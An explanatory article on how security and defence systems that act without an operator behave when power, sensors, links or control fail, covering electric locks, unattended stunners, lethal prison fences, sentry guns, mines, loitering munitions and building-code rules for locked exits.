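# Fail-safe and fail-deadly design in security and defence systems that act without an operator

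## What do fail-safe, fail-secure and fail-deadly mean?

Fail-safe, fail-secure and fail-deadly are engineering terms for what a system does when something it depends on stops working, such as its power supply, a sensor, its software or its contact with the people in charge of it. The condition it drops into is its default state. The default state matters far more in security and defence systems that act on people without an operator to approve or stop the action than it does in a washing machine. Such systems include doors that lock themselves, automatic stunners, loudspeakers built to drive people away, sentry guns, landmines and drones that pick their own targets.

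An electric door lock is the simplest example. Suppose a storeroom with a card reader on the corridor side loses power while an employee is inside. If the lock needs current to hold the door shut, the door unlocks. The employee can leave, but anyone in the corridor can walk in and take the stock. If the lock needs current to release the door, the door stays locked from the corridor and the stock is protected, but whether the employee can get out depends on the inside handle.

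The lock trade calls a lock that unlocks when it loses power "fail safe" and one that stays locked "fail secure". iDigHardware's *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022) and a technical bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), both define the terms this way and explain that they describe only the access side of the door, the outer side with the key, and not the egress side, from which people leave. On most doors the inside handle works mechanically, so people can still get out during a power cut even if the lock is fail secure.

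When one lock controls both entry and exit, no single default state protects both the stock and the employee. Electromagnetic locks work this way, as do the locks on some high-security rooms where, as NIH notes, people must scan a credential to get out as well as in. An unlocked door lets employees escape a fire, but it can also let in an intruder. Allegion, a lock manufacturer, warns against making every electric lock open in a power cut, because a break-in can be extremely dangerous for the occupants.

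Calling a design "safe" therefore requires saying whom it is safe for. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026), an essay on when machines should refuse orders, treats danger to the user, to the surroundings and to the machine itself as competing priorities. It holds that a machine should accept damage to itself to prevent harm to a human. Most designers would agree with putting people above property, but this does not help much when the people on either side of the door have conflicting interests.

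Guns and mines need broader definitions than locks do. A system is fail-safe if it is designed so that failure leaves it in the state least likely to injure people. It is fail-secure if whatever it protects stays protected when it fails. It is fail-deadly if failure or loss of command triggers the harmful action. A system can meet more than one of these definitions. For example, a storeroom door that, after a failure, stays locked from the corridor but opens freely from inside is both fail-safe and fail-secure.

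Designers usually make a system fail-safe by making its dangerous state depend on a supply of energy. On a truck, compressed air holds the spring brakes off, so they come on if a line bursts. On old railway signals, a cable held the arm up at "clear", and if the cable broke, the arm fell to "stop" under its own weight. Similarly, a mains-fed stunner is harmless without current. A pressure mine is different because the explosive carries its own energy and the victim's foot supplies the rest.

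Fail-safe design also differs from fault tolerance. A fault-tolerant system keeps working after a part breaks, typically because it has a spare, while a fail-safe system may stop working in order to block the hazardous operation. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, draws this distinction. In defence, stopping can also harm people. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) contrasts the classical practice of halting a system outside its tested conditions with the military preference for continuing in a degraded state, since "inaction can itself be a mission failure". An air-defence gun that shuts down will not shoot anyone by mistake, but it may let a missile through to the town behind it, so any judgement of which state is "least likely to injure people" has to include the people in the town.

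### Two senses of fail-deadly

Military planners adopted "fail-deadly", a play on "fail-safe", for systems meant to strike back even after the commanders are dead, especially in nuclear retaliation. In this sense of the term, the harm is intentional, and the designers want an enemy to know that breaking the system will set it off.

The term also covers systems that injure people unintentionally when they fail. Suppose the storeroom's inside handle also depended on the card reader, and the lock stayed shut without power. If a fire cut the power, the employee would be trapped inside. The installer meant to stop theft and did not think of this situation.

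A fair test of whether a system is fail-deadly by accident or by design is whether its designers would consider an injury it caused to be a defect. If they would, better engineering might fix the system. If they would say the system had worked, repairs will not help, because the decision to build it that way must change.

Some cases are harder to classify. Armies lay landmines because mines keep working without a command after the soldiers have left, but few of the people who laid them wanted to kill a farmer years after the war. Fail-safe designs can also cause unintended harm. When part of a self-driving car fails, its software may bring the car to a "minimal-risk condition", such as a halt. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of such methods, points out that this manoeuvre might cause a collision if other road users do not behave as the software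 assumes.

### "Fail-safe defaults" in computer security

The term "fail-safe" in computer security can mislead readers who know it from doors or brakes. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listed eight design principles for protecting information in computers, including "fail-safe defaults", which they said E. Glaser had suggested in 1965. A system that follows this principle refuses everyone unless it finds a permission for them, instead of admitting everyone and looking for reasons to refuse.

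They gave two practical arguments. First, the designers of any large system will overlook something, and an overlooked file stays closed if the default is to refuse access but open if the default is to allow it. Second, a fault in the mechanism itself is easier to notice when it blocks access. A legitimate user who is refused will complain and someone will fix the fault, but normal use may never reveal a fault that lets in a stranger.

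By the definitions above, refusing by default is a fail-secure rule because it protects the information. Its effect on people depends on what the system is being asked to permit. Refusing by default can trap someone behind a door, but it stops a gun from firing, so for weapons the computer scientist's rule and the safety engineer's rule mostly agree. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* describes the same logic for hazardous machinery. To keep permission from continuing by default, the machine runs only while it has a valid permit, and an uncertain or invalid protection state withdraws that permit.

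Saltzer and Schroeder's argument about mistakes applies less well to guns that fire without an operator. If such a gun fails to fire when it should, no user is there to complain, and the fault may go unnoticed for months, until the gun is needed. People notice a wrongful firing at once, but only after it has hurt someone. Owners therefore have to test for failures to fire.

### From sensor to stopping

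All the systems considered here, from a self-locking door to a drone, share a chain of five steps.

- **Sensor.** Something registers a person: a camera, a heat detector, a pressure plate, a card reader.
- **Decision.** A rule turns the reading into a yes or a no. It may be a trained image classifier or just a spring that gives way above a certain weight.
- **Arming.** This step makes the system able to act. It is separate from the trigger that makes it act, as taking off a pistol's safety catch is separate from pulling the trigger.
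- **Effector.** This is the part that acts on people: electrode, loudspeaker, lock, gun or warhead.
- **Stopping.** Something ends the action, such as a timer, a command, or the person's leaving the area.

The person who gets hurt often triggers the system's sensor. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), proposes to ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". That wording fits both an old pressure mine and a new drone with a camera.

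Armed forces have their own version of the chain, which Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe as find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. It divides the search for a target more finely and has no separate steps for arming or stopping. That is reasonable for a scheme that describes attacks, but those two steps matter a great deal for safety. Arming lets the designer require a second condition before the system can act. During the Cold War, American bombers sent towards the Soviet Union had to wait at a "fail-safe point" for a confirming order, and without it the crews would not arm their bombs.

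How much harm a stop command can prevent depends on the effector. A bullet or a warhead does its harm in an instant, so a stop command can only prevent the next shot, while the harm from a locked door, a shock or a very loud sound grows with time. A stunner that fires correctly and then fails to switch off may do more damage than one that fires at the wrong person for half a second.

### Four failures that need separate answers

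Any physical part in the chain can fail, including parts that engineers added for protection. Four kinds of failure need separate fixes, because a fix for one may not help with another, or may make it worse.

Lost power is the plainest. The designer decides in advance where springs, gravity or a battery will take the system when the supply goes.

When a sensor reading is wrong, the system has power and works as built, but it uses false information. It may act unintentionally when it should not, because of a fault or a wrong identification, which is called erroneous activation. It may also fail to act when it should, which is called failure on demand. Making a sensor less sensitive generally reduces erroneous activations but increases failures on demand. No default state helps much, because the system does not detect that anything has failed.

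Link loss is the loss of communication between a machine and the people who supervise it, though the machine itself may be working perfectly. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) includes protective stops for robots that an operator can no longer command. A drone in flight cannot simply switch itself off, and in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) each drone returns to base when its link degrades.

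An outsider who takes over a system may disable it or cause unauthorised activation, in which someone with no right to do so makes the system act. Saltzer and Schroeder explained that precautions against accidents are not enough, because a device that prevents mistakes gives little protection against someone who can deliberately bypass it. For example, a plastic cover over a firing button prevents accidental presses but does not stop someone who intends to fire.

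A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. The table shows three simplified designs, and real products differ in detail.

| Failure | Exit with an electromagnetic lock | Mains-powered gun that fires on its own | Buried pressure mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost power | The door opens, for thieves as well | The gun falls silent | Nothing changes, since the mine needs no supply |
| Wrong sensor reading | The exit sensor misses someone and the door stays shut | The gun shoots a bystander or ignores an attacker | The mine explodes under anyone heavy enough |
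| Link loss | The door stays shut if opening it takes a signal from the control room | The gun goes on firing unless its makers programmed it to stop | The mine has no link to lose |
| Takeover | An intruder opens the door or locks people in | An intruder turns the gun on its owners or switches it off | Someone digs the mine up and lays it elsewhere |

The gun is fail-safe when it loses power, at least for the people in front of it, and accidentally fail-deadly when it gets a wrong reading. If it loses its link, it could be either, depending on a few lines of software. The safe result for lost power is fragile, because an owner who worries about power cuts will add a backup battery, which keeps the gun running when the power fails.

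A claim that a system is fail-safe is incomplete unless it names the failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* limits the fail-safe requirement to a "specified class of credible failures". An attacker can also cause a failure on purpose to put the system in its default state. iDigHardware notes that a fail-safe lock on an outside door lets people into the building whenever the power is cut, and a burglar can cut the power.

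### What "without an operator" means

"Without an operator" means that nobody approves the individual action and nobody can reliably stop it. A person has always chosen the site, set the limits and switched the system on before leaving.

Official definitions of autonomous weapons are close to this but not the same. The US Department of Defense definition, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, covers weapons that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and it expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. States have also been negotiating a definition in an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty. Under the group's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft it has since replaced, a weapon still counted if a human had set the parameters of the target. The group's chair later told a United Nations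 committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to Lundgren and Wood, the agreed wording covers weapons that can identify, choose and attack a target, with deadly results, without a human operator stepping in. An automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, shows the chair explaining that the test is what a system can do, not what it was designed for.

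The expert group deals with lethal weapons, but much security equipment is less-lethal, meaning that its makers intend it to incapacitate or repel people without killing them, though it can still kill. Lundgren and Wood prefer the phrase "designed to be less lethal" because nobody can generally guarantee that a weapon will not kill. They also argue for looking at autonomy function by function. They are much less worried by a machine that follows a target a human has picked than by one that finds the target itself and then hands the tracking to a human.

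The word "reliably" excludes some supervisors who look like operators on paper. A guard with a stop button is not much of a safeguard if the gun fires within a second of detecting someone or if the guard is watching twenty screens, and is no safeguard at all once the link is down. A failure can therefore leave a supervised weapon without an operator while it is running, even if nobody decided that it should run that way.

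Definitions based on what a system "can" do have a related weakness. Lundgren and Wood object that, read strictly, they exclude a weapon that has temporarily broken down, so a rule for autonomous weapons might not apply to one while it was malfunctioning. Their own definition covers machines that can identify, select and engage targets "if properly functioning", so the rules still apply to a sentry gun with a faulty camera.

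## Which systems already use force without an operator, and how do they work?

Most systems that routinely use force without a person approving each action are simple, such as electrified fences, painfully loud alarms and landmines. Sentry guns and other machines with cameras and software can often act alone too, but their buyers have mostly kept a person in charge of the decision to use force. A sales brochure can therefore mislead by advertising an automatic mode that no customer uses.

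The safety of a less-lethal system depends a lot on how its action ends, because people can walk away from a loud noise but not from an electric shock that stops them from controlling their muscles.

### Stunners developed from the Taser

A Taser fires two darts on thin wires and sends pulses of current through the person they hit. The current makes the muscles contract uncontrollably, and the person falls. A police officer decides whether to fire the hand-held version, but inventors later tried to make one that could guard an area by itself.

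*Non-lethal area denial device* (McNulty, 1999) is a patent for a device designed to replace the anti-personnel landmine. A soldier sets it down and switches it on, and it arms itself after a delay that lets the soldier get clear. A motion detector, trip wire or pressure plate can then trigger it to fire darts across the ground in front of it, out to about 15 feet, and radio its position to nearby troops. The darts deliver current for about eight seconds in every nine or ten, for at least ten minutes, so that the troops have time to arrive and take prisoners. The short breaks are meant to let victims breathe.

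He claimed that the device would not kill or injure anyone, including civilians or friendly soldiers who set it off by accident. His main evidence was the record of the hand-held Taser, which more than 400 police agencies had used over 18 years. That record is weak support for an unattended device, because an officer can stop when the person on the ground looks unwell. The patented device continues for ten minutes whether it has caught a fit soldier or a child, and whether or not troops are coming.

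The device is fail-safe if it loses power, because a dead battery leaves it harmless. It also warns the troops by radio when the battery is low. Losing the radio link is more serious. Troops disarm the device from a distance with a coded signal, and if the signal can't get through, the device stays armed, so the design is not fail-safe for link loss.

Taser International later promoted a similar idea as Taser Remote Area Denial. *An Electrifying Sentry* (Christian, 2007) describes a system in which an infrared camera triggers the stunner. Software shows the operator where people are and lets the operator mark each one as friend or foe. Depending on the settings, the system fires automatically or on the operator's command. The operator can then shock people again to hold them until a response team arrives.

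The product that reached the market, the Taser Shockwave, is a rack of cartridges that can stun several people at once. According to *Less-Lethal TASER Shockwave*, a product description, someone fires it by pressing a button from up to 100 metres away. Wright reported in *A wall of Tasers* that it would not fire unless a human pulled the trigger. A company spokesman told him that a fully autonomous version was "pie in the sky at this point", but that the company was looking at it.

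### Why an automatic stunner may repeat the shock

If a camera fires a stunner whenever it detects someone inside a marked zone, the first shock drops the person inside the zone. When the current stops, the camera still detects someone there, so the system fires again. This can continue as long as the power and cartridges last, even with every part working as intended. A pressure plate would also keep detecting someone lying still, though a motion detector might lose track of them.

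An operator would see that the person was no longer a threat, but a system without one needs a built-in limit, such as a maximum number of shocks or a lockout that only a person can reset. A spoken warning isn't enough, because someone whose muscles have seized can't obey it.

Ordinary electrified security fences can be dangerous even at low energies. Many British car compounds and builders' yards have fences that give a short, unpleasant pulse, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator, wants limited to 5 joules. In *Electrified security fences* (2011), HSE advises that a single shock should not cause harm, but it warns inspectors about "mantraps", places where a person can get caught against the wires while the fence keeps pulsing. HSE knew of at least one person in the UK who had lost consciousness from repeated shocks, at a fence that broke the spacing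 rules, and it considered death from exhaustion a remote possibility.

HSE relies mostly on spacing to keep people from being trapped against an electric fence. The gap between the electrified wires and the outer fence should be either under 200 mm, too narrow for a person to enter, or over 1,000 mm, wide enough for them to get away. HSE also forbids barbed or razor wire nearby, because a person snagged on it can't let go of the fence. The fence sends an alarm when someone touches it or cuts a wire, but rescue depends on someone responding. California Civil Code section 835 provides for a device that lets first responders switch off a commercial electrified fence in an emergency.

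### Lethal prison fences

California's prison rules, in the California Code of Regulations' *Lethal Electrified Fences*, define a lethal electrified fence as one "installed for the lethal infliction of injury to escaping incarcerated persons". Guards at Calipatria State Prison switched on the state's first in November 1993, according to Prison Legal News' *California DOC Starts Use of Electric Fence*. It is 13 feet high and stands between two ordinary fences topped with razor wire, to keep people from reaching it by accident.

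A person who touches the electrified prison fence completes the circuit with their own body, so no sensor decides whether to act. News reports agree on 4,000 volts but not on the current. The Los Angeles Times' *State Prison Prepares to Turn On Death Fence* put it at 500 amperes, while Prison Legal News gave 650 milliamperes, several hundred times less. The lower figure is far more plausible, because about 70 milliamperes is enough to kill and 500 amperes at that voltage would take two megawatts.

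The current in the electrified prison fence continues after the victim collapses, until staff switch it off. Prison rules require someone trained to do this to be present before any authorised person enters the fence area. Staff must also inspect the area by eye at least once a shift. When something touches the wires, a radio alarm goes to a patrol vehicle that is on duty around the clock, according to the official abstract of *California Electrified Fences*.

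California built the fences mainly to save money. Escapes from its prisons had already fallen from 441 in 1972 to 72 in 1991, and most of the 72 were from low-security camps. The corrections department expected to save $42 million a year by staffing fewer gun towers once 19 prisons had fences. At Calipatria it planned to staff only two of the 12 towers. Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that a fence costing up to $1 million at the Lancaster prison would allow officers to leave 10 of 12 towers, each of which cost $225,000 a year to staff. At those costs the fence would pay for itself in about six months.

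The prison guards' union first supported the fences and then changed its mind. A guard in a tower could fire a warning shot, or hold fire if the prisoner had collapsed or surrendered, and the union's lobbyist complained that "we're losing the human factor". A department spokesman dismissed this as "scare tactics" to protect jobs. The union did have jobs to protect, but it was right about how the fence works, because the fence cannot respond to a surrender.

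Most of the deaths reporters documented in the early years were of birds. The Los Angeles Times article *Changes Made to Keep Electrified Prison Fences From Killing Birds* counted more than 3,000 at 25 prisons, including 145 burrowing owls, and by then the state had put up nets at 13 of the prisons. Each of those deaths was an erroneous activation, since warning signs and outer fences don't stop birds. Arizona, which uses stun fences, requires staff to record dead animals in what its Department of Corrections calls a "Stun Electrified Fence Kill Log".

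Deaths of prisoners are harder to establish. Early in 1994, California officials said that nobody had yet tried to cross the Calipatria fence. When the federal Bureau of Prisons was planning its own fences, a man named Allen told Police1, a police trade website, that he knew of no deaths or injuries on a lethal or stun-lethal prison fence in the United States. Even if he was right, prisoners may have stayed away from the wires, so the lack of deaths is not evidence that people can survive touching them.

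Quartz reported that the federal prison fences deliver a non-lethal warning shock on the first contact and a lethal one on the second. This seems an improvement, because one mistake no longer kills. However, the fence responds to contact regardless of intent, so it may kill a dazed prisoner who falls back against the wire as well as one who is still climbing. Human Rights Watch objects that an automated fence cannot judge whether killing someone is strictly necessary, which is partly a legal question.

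A lethal electric fence that loses power is harmless to touch, but then only the ordinary fences and any remaining guards can stop an escape. Clarke, in *Lethal Prison Electric Fences May Violate International Law*, found internal documents showing that one zone of the fence at Crossroads Correctional Center in Missouri was offline from May through July 2018. Such a fault matters more at a prison that has saved money by removing its tower guards, because they would have covered the gap. Lethal fences are still in use. In March 2025 the California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation (2025) described one around Kern Valley State Prison.

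### Electrified doors

IPIQ, a patent database, lists a 2017 US patent for a security system in which cameras feed a control unit run by a trained operator. When the operator identifies a threat, the control unit locks and electrifies the entry doors. Weapons on the cameras can then use further force on the attacker.

Putting a lock and a shock on the same door is risky because anyone who tries the handle to escape gets shocked, including the people the system is supposed to protect, if they are on the wrong side when the operator activates it. A power cut would end the shock, but whether the door then opened would depend on the kind of lock. The operator might prevent some mistakes, but would first have to know where everyone in the building was.

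### Sound devices

A sound barrier is a loudspeaker connected to an intruder alarm that makes a room so unpleasant that a burglar leaves. One example is the Inferno, from the Swedish manufacturer Indusec. Gizmodo's *Inferno Speaker Blaster Makes you Vomit* described it as playing four frequencies between 2 and 5 kilohertz at 125 decibels. Customers included the British pharmacy chain Boots and, according to Gizmodo, Russian nuclear weapon depots. The journalist Sharon Weinberger tried it briefly and called it the most unbearable noise she had ever heard. Gizmodo listed vertigo, nausea and chest pain as effects of longer exposure.

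The company based its safety case on a study from the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. As Gizmodo summarised it, the sound could damage hearing only if exposure was repeated or the level went above 130 decibels. There are two reasons to doubt that this makes the device harmless. First, a common workplace rule allows 85 decibels for eight hours and halves the time for every 3 decibels above that, so at 125 decibels a worker would use up the day's allowance in about three seconds. Second, in open space, halving the distance to a small loudspeaker adds about 6 decibels, so if the 125 decibels was measured a metre away, somebody half a metre away would hear about 131.

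The exception for repeated exposure also matters because an alarm that goes off by mistake every few weeks exposes the same shop staff each time, while a burglar might hear it once.

A sound barrier is much safer than an automatic stunner in most cases because people can end the exposure by leaving the room. The exceptions involve people who can't leave, such as a small child, someone who has fainted or an employee behind a door that has locked itself. Without a backup battery, the device goes silent in a power cut and a burglar can stay.

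Two other sound devices need a different analysis. A long-range acoustic device is a directional loudspeaker that police or soldiers aim at people, to give orders from a distance or to drive them back with a piercing tone. An operator chooses the target, so the main risks are that the operator plays it too loud or too close, or that bystanders are in the beam. A youth deterrent plays a tone so high that most adults can no longer hear it, typically to stop teenagers gathering outside a shop. It cannot distinguish troublemakers from anyone else who can hear it, including babies. The shopkeeper who switched it on may not be able to hear it, and so may not notice if it is too loud or has stayed on all night.

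### Paintballs and pepper gel

In April 2024 a Slovenian company, OZ-IT, announced a home security camera called PaintCam Eve that shoots at intruders. Popular Science's *Startup pitches a paintball-armed, AI-powered home security camera* describes a promotional video in which the camera warns a stranger to leave, counts down five seconds and then fires a paintball at his chest. The company also offered tear gas pellets. Owners could mark visitors as friend or foe in an app, according to The Next Web's *Intruders beware* (2024), and Core77 noted that they could set the camera to ask permission by phone before firing. The company gave no release date.

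In automatic mode the camera applies the refuse-by-default rule of computer security to people, and enforces it by firing projectiles. If the software fails to recognise the owner's daughter because she is wearing a hood, she may be hit in the chest by a paintball. Only the most expensive version was to include face recognition, so it was unclear how the cheaper ones would tell a burglar from a courier. The five-second countdown helps only people who understand it and can move quickly.

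Asking the owner before firing removes much of this risk, but the system can lose its link to the owner if their phone is off or out of range. A safe design would hold fire in that case.

Some American schools are testing drones in 2026 that use similar force, but people control them. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* covered schools in Colorado, Florida and Georgia and named the maker as Mithril Defense, while Straight Arrow News' *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings* named the company as Campus Guardian Angel. Both reports place the pilots in Austin, Texas. Deltona High School in Florida is among the first to have the drones. They are meant to reach an attacker within 15 seconds, according to *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026).

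The drones stay idle inside the school until someone presses a panic button. A team in Austin then takes over. One person looks for the attacker, another picks the best camera angles, and pilots fly the drones through the corridors. The company says their commander has at least ten years of hostage-rescue experience. The drones use sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel to distract and subdue the attacker, and the company aims to incapacitate the attacker within 60 seconds.

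Human pilots can still hit the wrong person. Kenneth Trump, a school safety consultant, told Straight Arrow News that the plan seems to assume an attacker who is isolated and easy to identify, which may not be true in the first moments. A pilot with seconds to choose between running teenagers on a video feed could easily make a mistake, but can also notice it and stop, or hold back when the picture is unclear.

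The drones also depend on their link to Austin. If it fails during an attack, the pilots can't use the gel, so the likely result is failure on demand. A hacker getting into the system would be worse, and the company's chief executive said losing control of the drones to someone else would be "catastrophic". Charles Branas, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, said the question of whether the drones work still needed funded research. Florida had already put $557,000 into trials in three school districts.

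### Sentry guns

A robotic sentry gun is a turret that detects and tracks people and, in some versions, can fire on them. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found only three models: the SGR-A1 and the Super aEgis II from South Korea, and the Sentry Tech from Israel. All three use ordinary and infrared cameras and recognise people mainly by heat and movement. The Super aEgis II can reportedly detect a person at 3 kilometres by day and 2.2 kilometres at night.

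None of these systems can tell a soldier from a civilian. The SGR-A1 can reportedly recognise arms raised in surrender, which the prison fence cannot do, but a wounded person may not be able to raise both arms.

The SGR-A1 and the Sentry Tech reportedly only alert an operator, who can talk to the person detected through the gun's audio equipment and then decide whether to shoot. The South Korean company DODAAM originally built the Super aEgis II to do everything itself, including giving a spoken warning. According to the company, prospective customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM then added three modes. In the first, an operator enters a password to unlock the gun and gives a separate command to fire. In the second, the gun acts on its own while an operator watches and can override it. In the third, nobody supervises it in real time. The company told a reporter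 that all its customers used the first mode.

A person must enter a password to arm the gun and then give a command before it fires. This is a good arrangement, but it depends on a setting. The owner can switch the same gun to a mode that needs no operator, and the only evidence that no owner has done so is a statement the maker gave before 2017. Buyers do have their own reason to be careful, since they asked for the safeguards.

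These guns are better documented along Israel's border with Gaza and at air bases in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates than on the Korean border. People often describe them as guarding the Korean border, but the evidence for this is mixed. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that South Korea developed its guns for possible use in the Demilitarized Zone, the strip between the two Koreas, but never fielded them there because the 1953 armistice bans weapons in the zone. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* mentions reports that the South Korean military tested the guns in the zone. Both accounts could be true, since the military could have tested the guns there without deploying them.

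A power cut stops the turret from firing. A false detection in the first mode takes up some of an operator's attention, but in the third mode it could kill a farmer or a deer.

### Ship defences, mines and loitering munitions

Automatic weapons that defend ships use much simpler information than sentry guns do. The American Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles in the last seconds before they would hit the ship. Boulanin and Verbruggen explain that its control system checks whether an object is approaching, whether it is on course to hit the ship, and whether its speed falls between set limits. The system does not target objects outside those limits, which the crew can change.

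Navies let these guns fire automatically because people react too slowly. A human supervises the gun and can abort, but has little time to judge. There is even less time with the small systems that protect tanks. If one takes 300 milliseconds to react, it can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the launcher was at least 400 metres away, which leaves no time to wait for approval. Armies that use these systems in effect decide to fire when they switch them on.

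At sea, speed and direction are good clues that an object is a threat, because few harmless objects head for a warship at the speed of a missile. Land is more crowded, and Boulanin and Verbruggen suggest that the higher risk of hitting the wrong thing explains why the land version of Phalanx can engage only incoming projectiles. Human supervision doesn't guarantee a correct decision. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that their equipment had correctly tracked. If a ship's gun loses power, the crew is exposed to incoming missiles.

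Mines have no supervisor. Pressure or a trip wire sets off the explosive, which may kill the victim or take off a foot, and a mine usually explodes only once. A simple mine needs no power supply, but some newer ones rely on a battery and become inert when it runs out, which is called self-deactivation.

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that flies around looking for a target and is destroyed when it hits one. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen called loitering weapons the only offensive type known to be able to find and attack targets by themselves. People decide beforehand where the weapon may fly, for how long, and what kind of target it may attack. According to IEEE Spectrum, the Israeli Harpy and Harop home in on the radio emissions of air-defence systems. They respond to a machine's signal rather than a person's body, but the crew beside the radar will probably die too. The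 weapon may lose its target if the enemy switches the radar off, and a civilian transmitter with a similar signal could attract it.

Loss of power is more dangerous in a flying weapon than in a fixed gun, because the flying weapon comes down, possibly with a live warhead. Loss of contact is a separate problem, because a munition that needs no further orders can keep searching for targets to attack.

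### The systems compared

Manufacturers rarely publish what their systems do when the power fails. Most of the power-loss entries below are therefore inferred from how the effector works, and assume no backup supply.

| System | Trigger | Human role | After power loss | After a false detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended stunner (1999 patent) | Motion detector, trip wire or pressure plate | Sets it out and can disarm it by radio | Harmless | Shocks the wrong person for ten minutes or more |
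| Taser Shockwave | Operator's button | Fires it | Cannot fire | Stuns the wrong people if the operator is mistaken |
| Pulsed security fence | Touch | Answers the alarm | No shock | Gives an unpleasant shock, and repeats it if the person is stuck |
| Lethal prison fence | Touch | Answers the alarm and switches the fence off | Harmless, but leaves a gap in the perimeter | Kills the animal or person touching it |
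| Electrified doors (patent) | Operator's command | Identifies the threat | No shock; the lock may open or stay shut | Traps or shocks the wrong people |
| Sound barrier | Intruder alarm | Installs and resets it | Silent | Hurts staff or visitors until they leave |
| Paintball camera | Unknown face or movement | Approves shots, if the owner chooses that setting | Cannot fire | Hits a visitor |
| School drones | Panic button, then a pilot | Flies them and uses the gel | Cannot fly | Sprays the wrong person if the pilot is mistaken |
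| Sentry gun | Heat and movement | Approves each shot, according to one maker | Cannot fire | Alerts the operator, or shoots a bystander in automatic mode |
| Close-in ship defence | Radar track with a threatening path and speed | Supervises and can abort | Ship loses its last defence | Fires on a harmless aircraft unless the crew aborts |
| Simple pressure mine | Weight | None after laying it | No change | Explodes under anyone heavy enough |
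| Radar-homing loitering munition | Radio emissions | Sets the area, time and type of target | Crashes, possibly with a live warhead | Attacks the wrong transmitter |

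## Should a locked exit open when something fails?

An exit should let people out whether or not its electronics are working, and American building codes require this of almost every door. The codes allow a few kinds of door to hold people in, such as for 15 seconds at the back of a shop or indefinitely in a dementia ward. Most of these doors must unlock when the fire alarm sounds or the power fails. Some doors in psychiatric wards and prisons may stay locked in both cases, because unlocking them could get someone hurt or killed.

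### How a door can be locked on one side only

An electromagnetic lock is a magnet on the door frame that grips a steel plate on the door. It holds only while current flows, so it releases in a power cut unless a backup battery powers it.

An electric strike replaces the metal plate in the door frame that receives the latch. A movable part called the keeper either traps the latch or lets it pass, and manufacturers can build it to do either when the current stops. iDigHardware explains that installers may use only the kind that traps the latch on fire doors, because a fire door has to stay latched to hold back flames and smoke. Other locks use current to control whether the outside lever turns, and these can also be built to either lock or unlock when the current stops.

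Nearly all doors with electric strikes or electrified levers have an ordinary lever or push bar on the inside that pulls the latch back mechanically, so the electronics control only who gets in. Lori Greene, who runs iDigHardware and manages codes for the lock maker Allegion, almost always chooses locks that stay shut from the outside, except where people need to get in during a fire alarm.

An electromagnetic lock has no latch for a handle to pull back, so something has to cut its current to release the door. Woestman (2020), in *Doors in the means of egress*, describes two ways to do this. A sensor can switch the magnet off when someone approaches from inside, or a switch in the push bar or lever can cut the current as the person uses it.

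A sensor can miss someone, so the codes require backups. iDigHardware's *FAQs about Electromagnetic Locks* (2022) lists a push button beside the door, a release triggered by the fire alarm or sprinklers, and a release when power is lost. The button must cut the magnet's power without going through the access-control computer, and the door must then stay unlocked for at least 30 seconds. A lock with a switch in the push bar needs only the release on power loss, because pushing the bar also cuts the current.

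Some proposed designs break these rules. A reader told iDigHardware about plans for a pharmaceutical warehouse where one door had a card reader on both sides and a pull station marked "door release". The building had no fire alarm or sprinklers. The vendor said the lock could be programmed to open on loss of power, but had set it to stay locked, which is more dangerous. Greene replied that, in her opinion, the pull station did not meet the model codes.

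### Which exits may stay shut

Two model codes cover most questions about locked exits in the United States. The International Code Council publishes the International Building Code (IBC), and the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes NFPA 101, the Life Safety Code. Each has legal force only where a state or city adopts it, often years after publication and with changes. A local official, usually a building inspector or fire marshal, decides whether a particular door complies.

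The normal rule in the 2024 IBC, quoted in iDigHardware's *Catching Up* (2025), is that a door with access control must be "readily openable from the egress side without the use of a key". An owner generally can't lock an exit and rely on the fire alarm to open it. Greene's *Decoded 4*, a set of training slides, gives the example of a librarian who wants to do this with an emergency exit. It also shows a photograph, labelled "Not OK!", of an exit with a sign telling people to pick up a phone to get out. People may need to leave because of an attack, a gas leak or a medical emergency, and none of these necessarily sets off a fire alarm.

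The codes make five main exceptions to free exit, or to free return from a stairwell. The lock industry helped write several of them. Its trade body, the Builders Hardware Manufacturers Association, proposes dozens of changes to door rules in each three-year code cycle, and it submitted the proposal for elevator lobbies. The industry's involvement adds technical detail to the rules, but it also means that companies that sell locks propose where exits may be locked.

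A delayed-egress lock holds a door shut for a short time after someone tries to leave. Shops use it to stop thieves walking out through a fire exit, and schools use it to stop small children wandering off. Locksmith Ledger's *Model Code Comparison* explains that pushing the door for up to three seconds sounds an alarm and starts a timer. The door opens after 15 seconds, or 30 if the local official agrees. A sign on the door must explain this. After the door opens, someone must reset the lock by hand, so that a member of staff comes to see what happened.

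A fire alarm, the sprinklers or a power failure immediately cancels the delay on a delayed-egress lock. NFPA 101 requires the lock to release by the time one heat detector or two smoke detectors have gone off. The IBC bans these locks from high-hazard buildings and allows only one on most escape routes, so that the delays don't add up.

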